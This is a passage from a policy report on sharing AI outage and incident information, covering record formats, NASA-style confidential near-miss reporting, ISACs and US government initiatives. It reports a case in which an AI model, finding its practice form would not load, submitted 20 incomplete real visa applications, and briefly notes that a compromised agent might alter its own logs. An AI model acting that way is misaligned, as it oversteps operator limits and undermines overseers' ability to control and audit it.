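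| TLP label | AMBER | GREEN |

The two records differ on almost everything except the facility. The exchange's software still matches them, because it requires only that the facility codes be identical and the onsets no more than 15 minutes apart. The exchange can then tell both customers that someone else has lost service in the same building, so the law firm stops blaming Tern's software and neither customer switches to another service that runs there. Since the clinic chose amber, the exchange should give the combined warning only to members who need it.

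The time alone would not have been enough. Suppose the exchange receives 200 unrelated reports a day, spread evenly over the day and over 100 facilities. A window of 15 minutes on either side is 1/48 of a day, so about four unrelated reports will fall within it. Requiring the same facility cuts that to 0.04, or one false match for every 24 reports. (Real reports bunch up in working hours and at the larger sites, so the true figures would be worse.)

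Now suppose the facility field is free text. The clinic writes "Harbor's Hillsboro site" and the law firm writes "HB building 4, Oregon". The rule doesn't match the two entries. A person or a language model might guess that they refer to the same place, but the guess could be wrong if Harbor has two buildings in Hillsboro.

If Tern's contract forbids the law firm from naming the facility, the firm leaves the field empty and the match fails again. The region doesn't help, because the two customers described it differently. The exchange has no good way to tell which of about five other records from the same half hour, including the law firm's, matches the clinic's.

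STIX would not fix this by itself, because each customer's software would assign the same building a different random identifier. But STIX records can refer to an outside catalog, so both customers could cite the same entry in a shared register of facilities. Someone would have to maintain that register, and hosts would have to tell customers which code applied to a given request. The technical part is easy. Cloudflare already attaches an identifier to its replies that includes a code for the data center that handled the request. It will probably take longer to persuade resellers to reveal whose machines they rent.

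### What to require and what to reveal

The facility code is useful because it is exact, and firms may want to hide it for the same reason. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, suggest that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains a good number of reports. They give VERIS as an example. Suppose a published form offers 20 industries, 50 regions and 30 kinds of service, or 30,000 combinations, and receives 2,000 reports a year. If the reports are spread evenly, about 94% will have a combination that no other report shares, and a competitor may be able to guess who filed them. With five industries, five regions and four kinds of service, each combination would have 20 reports on average.

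Broad categories, however, would have prevented the match between the clinic and the law firm. A sensible arrangement is for firms to give the exchange the exact code and for the exchange to publish only the region. Scrambling the code with a public formula instead would give little protection, even though nobody would have to trust the exchange. There are only a few hundred facilities, so anyone could scramble every code on the list and find the match.

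If a form also has mandatory fields that reporters can't answer yet, the exchange will collect guesses that look like facts. The labels "known", "estimated" and "unknown" are a good remedy, and "withheld" should be a fourth. If the law firm enters "unknown", the exchange can ask Tern for the facility. If it enters "withheld", the exchange can ask whether the firm would confirm a match in private. If the field were empty, the exchange wouldn't know which to do. OASIS has a similar rule for the number of people or systems affected. A missing number means the firm is not sharing it, and a firm that wants to report zero must enter zero.

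Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory, since a longer form is more useful to investigators but a greater burden on everyone else. For outages, it would probably be enough to require the onset, service, upstream provider, facility and TLP label, with "unknown" always allowed. The model version can be optional for most outages, but it should be mandatory when the model returned bad answers, because a faulty new version may be the cause.

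First reports will also contain mistakes, and the form should make these easy to correct. Under the proposal by Sidhu and colleagues, whoever receives the initial report gives it a number, and the reporter cites that number in every follow-up. On the European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents, the reporter at first states only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report. This seems right. The law firm's first record blamed Tern, and without a correction, someone's statistics would list Tern as the cause of an outage that it only suffered. A recipient whose software fetches records through TAXII will normally get the corrected version on its next visit, but someone who saved the first version as a PDF may miss it.

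Corrections are also easier if the record keeps its history. In the STIX draft, when an outage gets worse, the firm closes the old impact entry and links it to a new one. A reader can see that the clinic's service was slow for ten minutes before it failed completely, which may be a clue to the cause.

The failure at Harbor could reasonably produce three records, one each for Harbor's power fault, the clinic's outage and the law firm's outage. The STIX draft has a "led to" relationship that can link the first record to each of the others. The draft also lets a firm mark one record as a duplicate of another, but that would be a mistake here because the clinic and the law firm suffered different losses. With the records linked, an analyst can count one cause and two affected customers, and anyone who quotes a number should say whether it refers to causes or customers.

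### Records for AI agents

Incident records need to be longer for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email or a database. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might switch to a backup model when its main model fails for ten minutes, halfway through a batch. If the main model had not finished updating the agent's notes, the backup could read them and pay 300 customers a second time. An ordinary outage record would show a ten-minute failure and a successful switch, but it would not explain the duplicate refunds.

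Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a record should include when someone attacks an agent. Most of their fields would help with the refunds too:

- the messages between the agent and its users, and the text of the model's reasoning
- what the agent read from its memory or from outside sources, and what it changed
- which tools it could use and which it did use, with the exact instructions and replies
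- how much freedom its designers gave it, and how much it had at the time
- who or what started the task, and every person or agent that passed it on
- the other agents involved and the messages among them

The list pairs what the agent could do with what it did, because an agent chooses its tools as it works. The paper also warns that components can each work as intended and still fail in combination. In the refund example, the backup model followed the notes exactly.

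Investigators can't reconstruct most of this information after an incident, so the organization has to log it while the system runs. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems and requires that they be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool use, memory changes or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker alters an agent's memory gradually.

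Logs this detailed are dangerous to share because they can contain customers' messages, trade secrets and the agent's login credentials for other systems. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a firm should keep from the part it should disclose, though they leave open where to draw the line. They also note that an attacker might cause an incident just to force a company to reveal secrets in its report, or that a compromised agent might alter its own logs. The shop should at least store the logs where the agent cannot change them.

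### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for an exchange of incident records called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would promptly notify any organization affected. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the model, its tools, the people operating it and its suppliers, and no single vendor would control the findings.

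SAFE could publish its results as reusable tests, detection rules and policies that software can read. These may be more useful for agents than a list of suspicious addresses. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, pointed out that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be "no patch to issue" and no flaw to catalog. Even then, other firms can run a shared test on their own agents.

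The draft is less clear about ordinary outages. The Linux Foundation, which is helping to promote the plan, complained that the industry has no widely adopted way to share "AI operational failures" in confidence, and these certainly include a power fault at an inference host. But the draft's first principle refers to AI security incidents. The backers have asked the public to help develop the guidelines, so they could still include accidents and add a field for the facility.

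## Collecting near misses in confidence

Engineers seldom report near misses, the outages and accidents that almost happened. Few laws require a report, and the engineer who caught the mistake may also have made it. But organizations can learn as much from near misses as from disasters. Near misses are far more common, and the people involved can usually explain what happened. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that an aircraft's crew may not survive an accident, and that survivors have strong reasons not to admit an error.

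### The near miss before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no way to pass the warning to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*.

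United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that the wording of these clearances confused its crews. In *Secret is safe*, an article from the private pilots' association AOPA, a former director of the reporting system recalled that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA started its own reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the recipient, understandably, since the FAA also punishes pilots. The union suggested NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't enforce flying rules. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA provides funding, but NASA pays for the director, an arrangement that NASA (2017) credits with protecting the system's independence.

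The airlines could have kept reports of near misses in their own internal systems. NASA argues that fear of liability distorts such systems, that a company may suppress reports that make it look bad, and that the rest of the industry never sees the lessons. NASA is defending its own program, but the United case supports its argument.

### From report to alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, handle a report.

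1. A pilot, a mechanic or anyone else describes what happened, online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigators, with the names still attached.
3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, the analysts remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
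4. They group reports about the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
6. The analysts add the cleaned report to a public database and destroy the original.

Removing identifying details takes judgment. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) labels some airports "ZZZ" and gives one radio frequency as "XXX.XY" in its reports. But it keeps the names of Monterey and Teterboro, because the reports about the airspace there would be useless without them.

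ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts, or one for every 343 reports. It has received more than 2.3 million reports in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). As of 2018, only about 7% of the reports received had reached the public database.

Recipients of NASA's alerts often act on them, although NASA cannot order them to. In 2023 an alert led the FAA to find that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction. Another alert concerned a solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors dazzled passing pilots. The mirrors were eventually turned so that they no longer dazzled them.

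### What the FAA promises in return

The FAA may not use a report against the reporter or anyone else in it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. It can still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from an air traffic controller. In that case, under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

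- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

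This is why the returned strip matters. It proves the date of the report, and NASA has no copy. Air traffic controllers have a separate program with its own terms. People also report for reasons other than the promise. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports involve no infraction.

### The European approach

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes much of this reporting compulsory. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed kinds of events that may pose a significant risk. They usually report these to their own employer, and they can report anything else voluntarily.

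| | US: ASRS | EU: Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | For listed events; voluntary for the rest |
| First recipient | NASA | Usually the employer, which informs the authority |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 72 hours for the person, then 72 hours for the employer |
| Protection from the state | No fine or suspension, under the conditions above | No proceedings over inadvertent violations known only from the report, subject to national criminal law |
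| Protection from the employer | None in the FAA's policy | The employer may not penalize people for what a report reveals |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate acts, incompetence, a recent violation | Willful misconduct; severe and obvious disregard of a clear risk |

The EU's version is better at getting problems fixed. An employer that finds a safety risk must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days, and normally its final results within three months. It must also tell its staff what it changed. But the people handling reports at the company know who filed each one, so reporters depend on the law and their employer's good faith for protection. Each country must name a body to which staff can complain about retaliation.

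The regulation also distinguishes "disidentified" information, which contains no personal data such as people's names, from "anonymised" information, which also leaves out the organization's name and any detail from which a reader could infer who was involved. The standard for anonymised information would be very hard to meet in AI.

### One report, four providers

Suppose that four companies provide most of the AI models in a market, and an engineer at one of them sends this invented report to an independent body like NASA:

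> Our deployment tool updates one region, waits an hour and then updates the next. On the Sunday the clocks went forward, it counted the missing hour as the wait and went straight to a second region. The update was faulty. I saw errors and stopped it after two of our 14 regions. We had spare capacity on our own chips, so no customer noticed.

The report names nobody. A rival who knows nothing else has a 25% chance of guessing the company, or odds of 1 to 3. But the report contains three clues: the 14 regions, the company's own chips and the Sunday update. Suppose each clue is three times as likely to fit company A as any of the others, and the clues are independent. After the first clue, the odds that the report came from A are 3 to 3, or 50%. After the second they are 9 to 3, or 75%, and after the third they are 27 to 3, or 90%.

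A pilot is harder to identify because many more pilots file reports. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 5,792 reports in June 2026, and a reader with three equally good clues would have less than a 1% chance of picking the right pilot.

Rules from other fields don't help much. The Arkansas Department of Health's *ADH Small Numbers Standards* (2025) tells analysts to suppress most nonzero counts below ten so that readers can't identify patients. With four providers, every count of providers is below ten. Readers can also work out one company's count by subtraction. If the body announces 12 reports in a quarter and three companies say publicly that they filed a total of five, the fourth filed seven.

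If the body waited until three of the four companies had reported the same problem, most warnings would never go out. Assuming, for illustration, that each company has a 20% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least three will is about 3%. A better option is to admit cloud operators, inference hosts and large customers that run their own models. With 40 organizations, a reader with the same three clues could be only 41% sure that the report came from company A.

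The best protection is probably to publish the hazard and leave out what happened at the company: "Some deployment tools measure waiting times by the local clock and skip a wait when the clocks go forward. Check yours before March." This notice contains none of the three clues, and any company can act on it. It omits some information, such as how close the company came to an outage. It also won't work for a fault in equipment that only one company owns, although then there are no other operators to warn.

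None of this hides the engineer from their own employer. The company already knows about the faulty update, and if only three people were on duty that night, it can infer that the engineer is probably one of them.

### What an AI reporter has to fear

The FAA's offer would do little for this engineer, who has no license for a regulator to suspend and probably broke no law. The engineer's main risks are losing their job and being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An AI scheme that takes reports from employees would therefore need protection closer to the EU's, agreed to by the companies in advance. The railroad industry also has a limited number of large firms, and NASA explains that its confidential system for railroads rests on agreements between the regulator and the individual railroads.

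A company that reports its own near miss has different worries, mainly lawsuits, regulators and rivals. It can investigate before reporting and supply better evidence, but its lawyers will probably edit the report. A customer risks less by reporting but sees less of what happened. No customer could have reported the clock problem, for example, because none noticed it. Customers are more useful for reporting near misses on their own side, such as when an employee catches a model's wrong answer just before acting on it.

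AI reports can also expose people who had nothing to do with the event. A pilot's report is a short account in the pilot's own words, but an investigator studying an AI agent's behavior may need its logs, including users' messages. Pustozerova and colleagues note that incident reports will have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Replacing users' names with codes may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that undo this kind of protection.

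For outages, the simplest approach is to collect the engineer's account and leave the logs with the company. An engineer can explain the clock problem without sharing any user's messages. Near misses involving an agent's behavior are harder to handle, so a scheme might do well to start with outages.

### Proposals and existing schemes

AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, the plan led by Nvidia, is the closest proposal to NASA's model. Unlike NASA, Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that would report, so an independent host would make the draft's promise of neutrality easier to believe. A university could host the exchange, as Georgia Tech did for the Conficker group.

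Other proposals give government a larger role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested, recommended whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm that AI models cause once they are in use. It suggested that existing regulators could act on many of the problems reported. The Georgetown researchers' compulsory scheme would also cover near misses.

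The two approaches conflict to some extent. A compulsory scheme would collect reports from companies that would never volunteer them. But it is hard to enforce a duty to report something that only two or three people know about, and those people may keep quiet if they expect the regulator to punish someone. The EU's aviation rules combine a duty to report with protection for those who do, although an AI version would first need a list of reportable events. Sidhu and colleagues treat the line between an incident and a near miss as an open problem.

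Collecting the reports in one place also raises security concerns. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting system. A file of every provider's near misses would be very useful to an attacker. Destroying the original reports, as NASA does, reduces this risk, but investigators then cannot consult them again when a similar event occurs.

Some existing arrangements partly meet this need. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of "near harm" from anyone, but it is public and uses a leaderboard to encourage submissions. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk. That channel would not cover an ordinary outage, and a report that stays inside the company does not reach other developers, just as United's warning in 1974 did not reach other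 airlines.

### What the reports cannot measure

A count of near-miss reports has the same weakness as other incident counts, because it depends on how willing people are to report. Suppose one AI provider has 100 near misses in a year and its staff report 30% of them, while another has 250 and its staff report 2%. The first files 30 reports and the second files five, so the safer company looks six times as dangerous. If customers or regulators ranked providers this way, the first company would soon start reporting less.

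The FAA warns against using ASRS reports to determine trends. Between February and June 2026, for example, monthly reports rose by 36% while monthly alerts fell from 36 to 35, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that flying had become more hazardous. The reports may also be wrong, since NASA does not verify them. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. A single report can still reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, no matter how many similar incidents go unreported.

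Reporting a hazard also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In a report that NASA published in August 2026, an air traffic controller begged for a review of an approach to Teterboro airport, near New York, where small planes cross the path of descending jets. The controller wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years". Because NASA published the report with the airport's name, pilots can at least take care there.

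An AI company could report a dangerous weakness in confidence, leave it in place and tell its customers nothing. Aviation limits this risk by keeping the report confidential without shielding the event itself from investigation. Accidents and crimes fall outside the promise of confidentiality, the FAA can act on evidence from other sources, and filing with NASA does not replace any report that the law requires. An AI scheme should copy all three rules. It could also give companies a deadline of, say, 90 days to fix a serious hazard, then warn affected customers if the hazard remains, even if they can guess which company reported it.

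## Building a standing center for sharing

Someone has to keep contact lists up to date and check the entries in a record exchange, and a near-miss system needs analysts whom reporters trust. In many industries, an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) does this kind of work. An ISAC is a member organization, usually for one sector, that collects, analyzes and distributes warnings. The US has more than two dozen, for sectors such as health care, electricity and retail. It does not yet seem to have one for AI, although the White House called for one in July 2025.

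### What an ISAC does

ISACs go back to a directive that President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. It encouraged companies to set up a center for sharing warnings about threats to critical infrastructure, suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model, and left the design to industry. The directive covered equipment failures and human error as well as attacks. Financial firms opened the first center, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and it now has thousands of members in more than 70 countries.

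Members routinely send reports of suspicious emails, malware and attempted break-ins to FS-ISAC. Its analysts compare the reports, add what they know from other sources, attach a Traffic Light Protocol label and send out the result. If three banks report fake invoices from the same address in one morning, the other members can block that address by lunchtime. Members also talk directly in chat groups and on regular calls, and rehearse for emergencies together.

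In a crisis, FS-ISAC holds calls for the whole membership, works out what is known and passes it to the Treasury and CISA. Members may also send people to help. Denise Anderson, who now runs Health-ISAC, told a 2026 conference that in 2012, hackers linked to Iran were flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic and knocked out a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as one of their targets. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), FS-ISAC members sent staff to the bank and helped it restart.

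Members pay most of the center's costs, and larger firms pay more. In the 2010s, FS-ISAC's published annual dues ranged from a few hundred dollars for the smallest banks to about $50,000 for the largest.

Members can submit reports anonymously, which protects them but prevents recipients from judging a report by who wrote it. In FS-ISAC's early days, banks were reluctant to put their names on reports. Anderson said this discouraged others from sharing at all, and that members contributed more once they could see who was contributing. She has an interest in the model's success, but her account fits what researchers have found about trust among network engineers. It suggests that a new center should offer anonymity in the hope that members will gradually start putting their names on reports.

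Members pay in large part for the analysts' judgment. At the same conference, Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC worried that AI could speed up alerts but fill them with noise, and that members would then stop trusting the center. Health-ISAC is more willing to experiment and is looking at whether AI can help it send alerts faster.

### What happened when the Multi-State ISAC lost federal money

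The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, serves state and local governments, from state agencies to small towns and school districts. For about two decades, federal money paid for much of its work and membership was free. It had more than 18,000 members by 2025. CISA cut about $10 million in funding in March 2025 and ended its funding agreement that September. MS-ISAC then began charging for membership.

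Many members would struggle to pay or to do the work themselves. A significant share of local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The pilot, which began in September 2026, will test whether OpenAI's technology can help such governments find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. This may help individual governments, but it doesn't replace reports from towns that have dropped out.

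Those missing reports also hurt the members who stay. Suppose, using guesses for illustration, that an attack hits 50 towns in its first few hours and each member it hits has a 5% chance of reporting it promptly. If all 50 are members, the chance that the center hears about the attack is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If only 10 are still members, the chance falls to about 40%. A town that leaves to save money therefore makes the service worse for its neighbors, which is a good argument for public funding, although a new government could cut the money.

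### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that many organizations use to detect attacks on their Windows computers. The update made the software crash, which also crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had installed it usually crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. This systemic failure, which involved no attacker, led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations.

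No center could have warned its members of the CrowdStrike outage in time, because the computers failed at almost the same time. But victims urgently needed to know that the outage was not an attack, how to repair their machines, and which offers of help were fraudulent. CrowdStrike's first technical notice was behind a customer login, so people copied the instructions onto public forums. Health-ISAC and other centers passed on the repair steps and warned members about criminals posing as CrowdStrike support.

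The repair was simple but slow. Someone had to start each machine in a special mode, often in person, and delete one file. Many machines needed a recovery key for their encrypted disks, and some companies had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. A firm that had found a way around this could save another firm hours, and an ISAC is a natural place to ask. But most of the messages went only to members, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the messages helped.

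The ISACs could deal with an accident under their existing mandates. Their members were in trouble, and their analysts were already on duty. FS-ISAC also works from an all-hazards crisis playbook. An AI center chartered only for security threats would have had to decide that morning whether it was allowed to help.

### What the US government has set up for AI

Since January 2025 the US government has started or proposed several ways of sharing information about AI. Few of them clearly cover accidental outages.

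| Arrangement | What it is for | State in early December 2026 | Accidental outages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI collaboration playbook | Voluntary reports of AI-related security incidents and flaws | Published January 2025 | No |
| AI-ISAC | Warnings about AI security threats, for all critical sectors | Apparently not open | Not in its stated purpose |
| ANCHOR-CI | Joint planning by officials and infrastructure operators | Established July 2026 | Probably, but for planning and advice |
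| AI and cybersecurity coordination group | Finding and fixing software vulnerabilities | Set up July 2026 | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal policy on AI risk, including a reporting system | At work until about mid-February 2027 | Undecided |
| Guidance on control incidents | Cases in which an AI agent oversteps its limits | Published October 2026; voluntary | Only if the agent's overstep caused the outage |

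CISA wrote its playbook with companies and foreign agencies, after exercises in which they rehearsed attacks on AI systems. The playbook tells a company what to include in a voluntary report and what CISA will do with the report. It would be of little use to a company whose model had gone down after a bad update.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to set up the AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the National Cyber Director's office. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was going through the agencies and that he had no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials did not want to duplicate what private groups already do. The government does not seem to have announced a launch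 since then.

Another part of the same plan deals with failures more broadly. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two federal standards officials, quotes the plan's call for planning so that, "if systems fail", the effects on critical services are small. That wording covers outages. The plan was evidently written with AI service breakdowns in mind, but it calls for better response plans to handle them and leaves the sharing center to deal with threats.

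The government was meanwhile rebuilding an older channel. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let officials and infrastructure companies discuss weaknesses in private, without the open-meeting rules that normally apply to federal advisory groups. The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025. Its replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) describes it as a set of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director.

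ANCHOR-CI covers natural disasters as well as cyber threats, according to CyberScoop, so its councils could reasonably discuss what hospitals should do if a major AI provider fails. CISA also wanted the new framework to allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and AI outages would be a sensible one. But a council that meets to give advice can't help during an outage that happens in the middle of the night.

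The coordination group has a much narrower job. It may prevent some outages by getting software flaws fixed, but it has no role once a service is down. Advanced models can find such flaws very quickly, but without coordination several companies may search the same program while flaws in another go unfixed. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The White House announced the group in July. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not name them.

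### The October 2026 task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. One of the report's three subjects is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

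*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is designing a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. "Other issues" could include a long outage, but the examples are all about security.

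Clayton said the members had also set up three subcommittees to handle work with private infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. In November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The incident-reporting subcommittee looks like the easiest place to add outage reporting, since its rules are still unwritten. It could start with failures that last several hours and affect a critical service.

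The task force's public plans have left out CISA, the agency that already has working relationships with infrastructure operators. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought this omission could make it harder for the task force to work with those operators. CISA still does related work. The day after the task force's first meeting, CISA published guidance with the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

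That guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, over two separate months, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing both with the three agencies. An agent that deleted a live database against its instructions and took a service down would presumably count as a control incident, though the same outage caused by a person's mistake would not.

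### Agreements among companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. Slides from a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list these as exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making weapons. The list does not include accidental outages, and the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

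Still, the agreement shows that the largest developers can settle terms for sharing information with their rivals. Adding a fourth category for outages would probably be easier than negotiating a new agreement. The forum's main weakness for this purpose is that its members are all developers. Some of them also run clouds, but the hospitals and banks that depend on their models are not members.

Canada's phone companies have an agreement that does cover accidents. On 8 July 2022, a mistake during an upgrade shut down the network of Rogers, one of the country's largest carriers, for most of a day. More than 12 million customers lost service, many could not call emergency services, and debit payments failed across the country. Rogers' rivals offered to help, but Rogers could not move its customers to their networks because its engineers had lost access to its own network.

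The government told the carriers to agree on a plan, and by September they had signed one. They promised to carry one another's customers in an emergency where possible, to help one another in other ways, and to follow a common procedure for informing the public and the authorities. Competitors can therefore agree to help one another through ordinary failures, at least after a major outage and under pressure from a minister. AI companies would find it harder to serve a rival's customers than phone carriers do, since a different model gives different answers, but they could easily adopt a similar procedure for informing people.

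Japan's AI Safety Institute has written a framework for responding to AI incidents, but the framework guides individual organizations and does not create a center for sharing. The institute warns that an organization may shut down far more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident reaches. Reports from other organizations would help it judge that.

### A new center or a unit in an existing one

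IT-ISAC, the ISAC for technology companies, thinks a separate AI center is unnecessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker might use, and that no ISAC exists for phishing or any other single method. Existing centers look at all the threats to their members together, and each knows how its own sector works. They already discuss AI threats, they exchange warnings through a national council, and the government can already send them what it knows. A new body would take time and money to do the same work.

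This argument is strong for attacks, although IT-ISAC also has an interest in avoiding a competitor. It is weaker for outages. When a hospital loses the model that sorts its messages, the failure is in its AI supplier. The same failure may have hit banks and schools that belong to other ISACs or to none, so someone has to compare their reports.

Supporters want a new center because AI cuts across sectors. Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later build "a separate, parallel group". In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a new center where the government and AI companies would share information about dangerous uses of AI. She cites June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and, in her view, both sides had to improvise the rules. Her point that people need to know each other before a crisis applies equally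 to outages. But her center would depend on highly classified intelligence, and engineers at a small inference host need to learn that a data center has lost power without waiting for a security clearance.

A unit inside IT-ISAC, with its own members and rules, seems the best way to start sharing information about outages, partly because of cost. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five analysts once leave and training are counted. A new center would probably want two desks, and its ten analysts would cost $2 million a year at a guess of $200,000 each. An existing center that already has people on duty at night might need only one more desk, at $1 million a year. The unit could become independent later if it outgrew IT-ISAC.

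### Who joins, what they report and who pays

A group made up only of developers would be small, and its members would soon know one another. It would have missed the cause of the July 2026 Azure outage, which was in Microsoft's network. OpenAI could have told the others that it was moving traffic out of a region, but only the cloud operator could have explained why. So the cloud companies and inference hosts should be members from the start.

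Users are harder to include because there are so many of them. The engineers would be much less frank on a mailing list with thousands of hospitals and banks. The users' own ISACs could represent them instead. An analyst from Health-ISAC could collect reports from hospitals, tell the AI unit that 30 of them had lost the same service, and send back whatever the providers agreed to release. Most small businesses don't belong to an ISAC, so the unit would also need to post a short public notice.

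The unit should accept reports of accidents as well as attacks, since members often can't tell the two apart in the first hour. AI services fail so often that minor reports could overwhelm the analysts, but a threshold would prevent most of this. Members could report a failure only if it has lasted 30 minutes, seems to come from a shared supplier, or might be an attack. Legal protection is another difficulty, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the main US law that shields companies when they share warnings, was written to address attacks.

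Private money is more dependable for the core of the budget, given what happened to MS-ISAC. With 40 members, a $2 million center would cost each an average of $50,000, about what the largest banks once paid FS-ISAC. If the five biggest companies paid $200,000 each, the other 35 would pay about $29,000 each. But those five would supply half the budget, and any of them might pressure the center to soften a warning about its own outage. The analysts should therefore be able to send a warning without the approval of the company it concerns. Public money would be most useful for members who can't pay, such as a small host or a university lab, and the center could keep running if a government withdrew that funding.

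## Legal protection for firms that disclose failures

A sharing center for AI outages would need its members' lawyers to cooperate as well as their engineers. A frank warning helps other firms, but it can also help a customer sue the firm that sent it. Legislators have tried to solve this with safe harbors, legal rules that protect defined conduct, such as sharing a warning, from liability. The main American safe harbor covers attacks much better than accidents, and it is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

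### What a firm risks by disclosing

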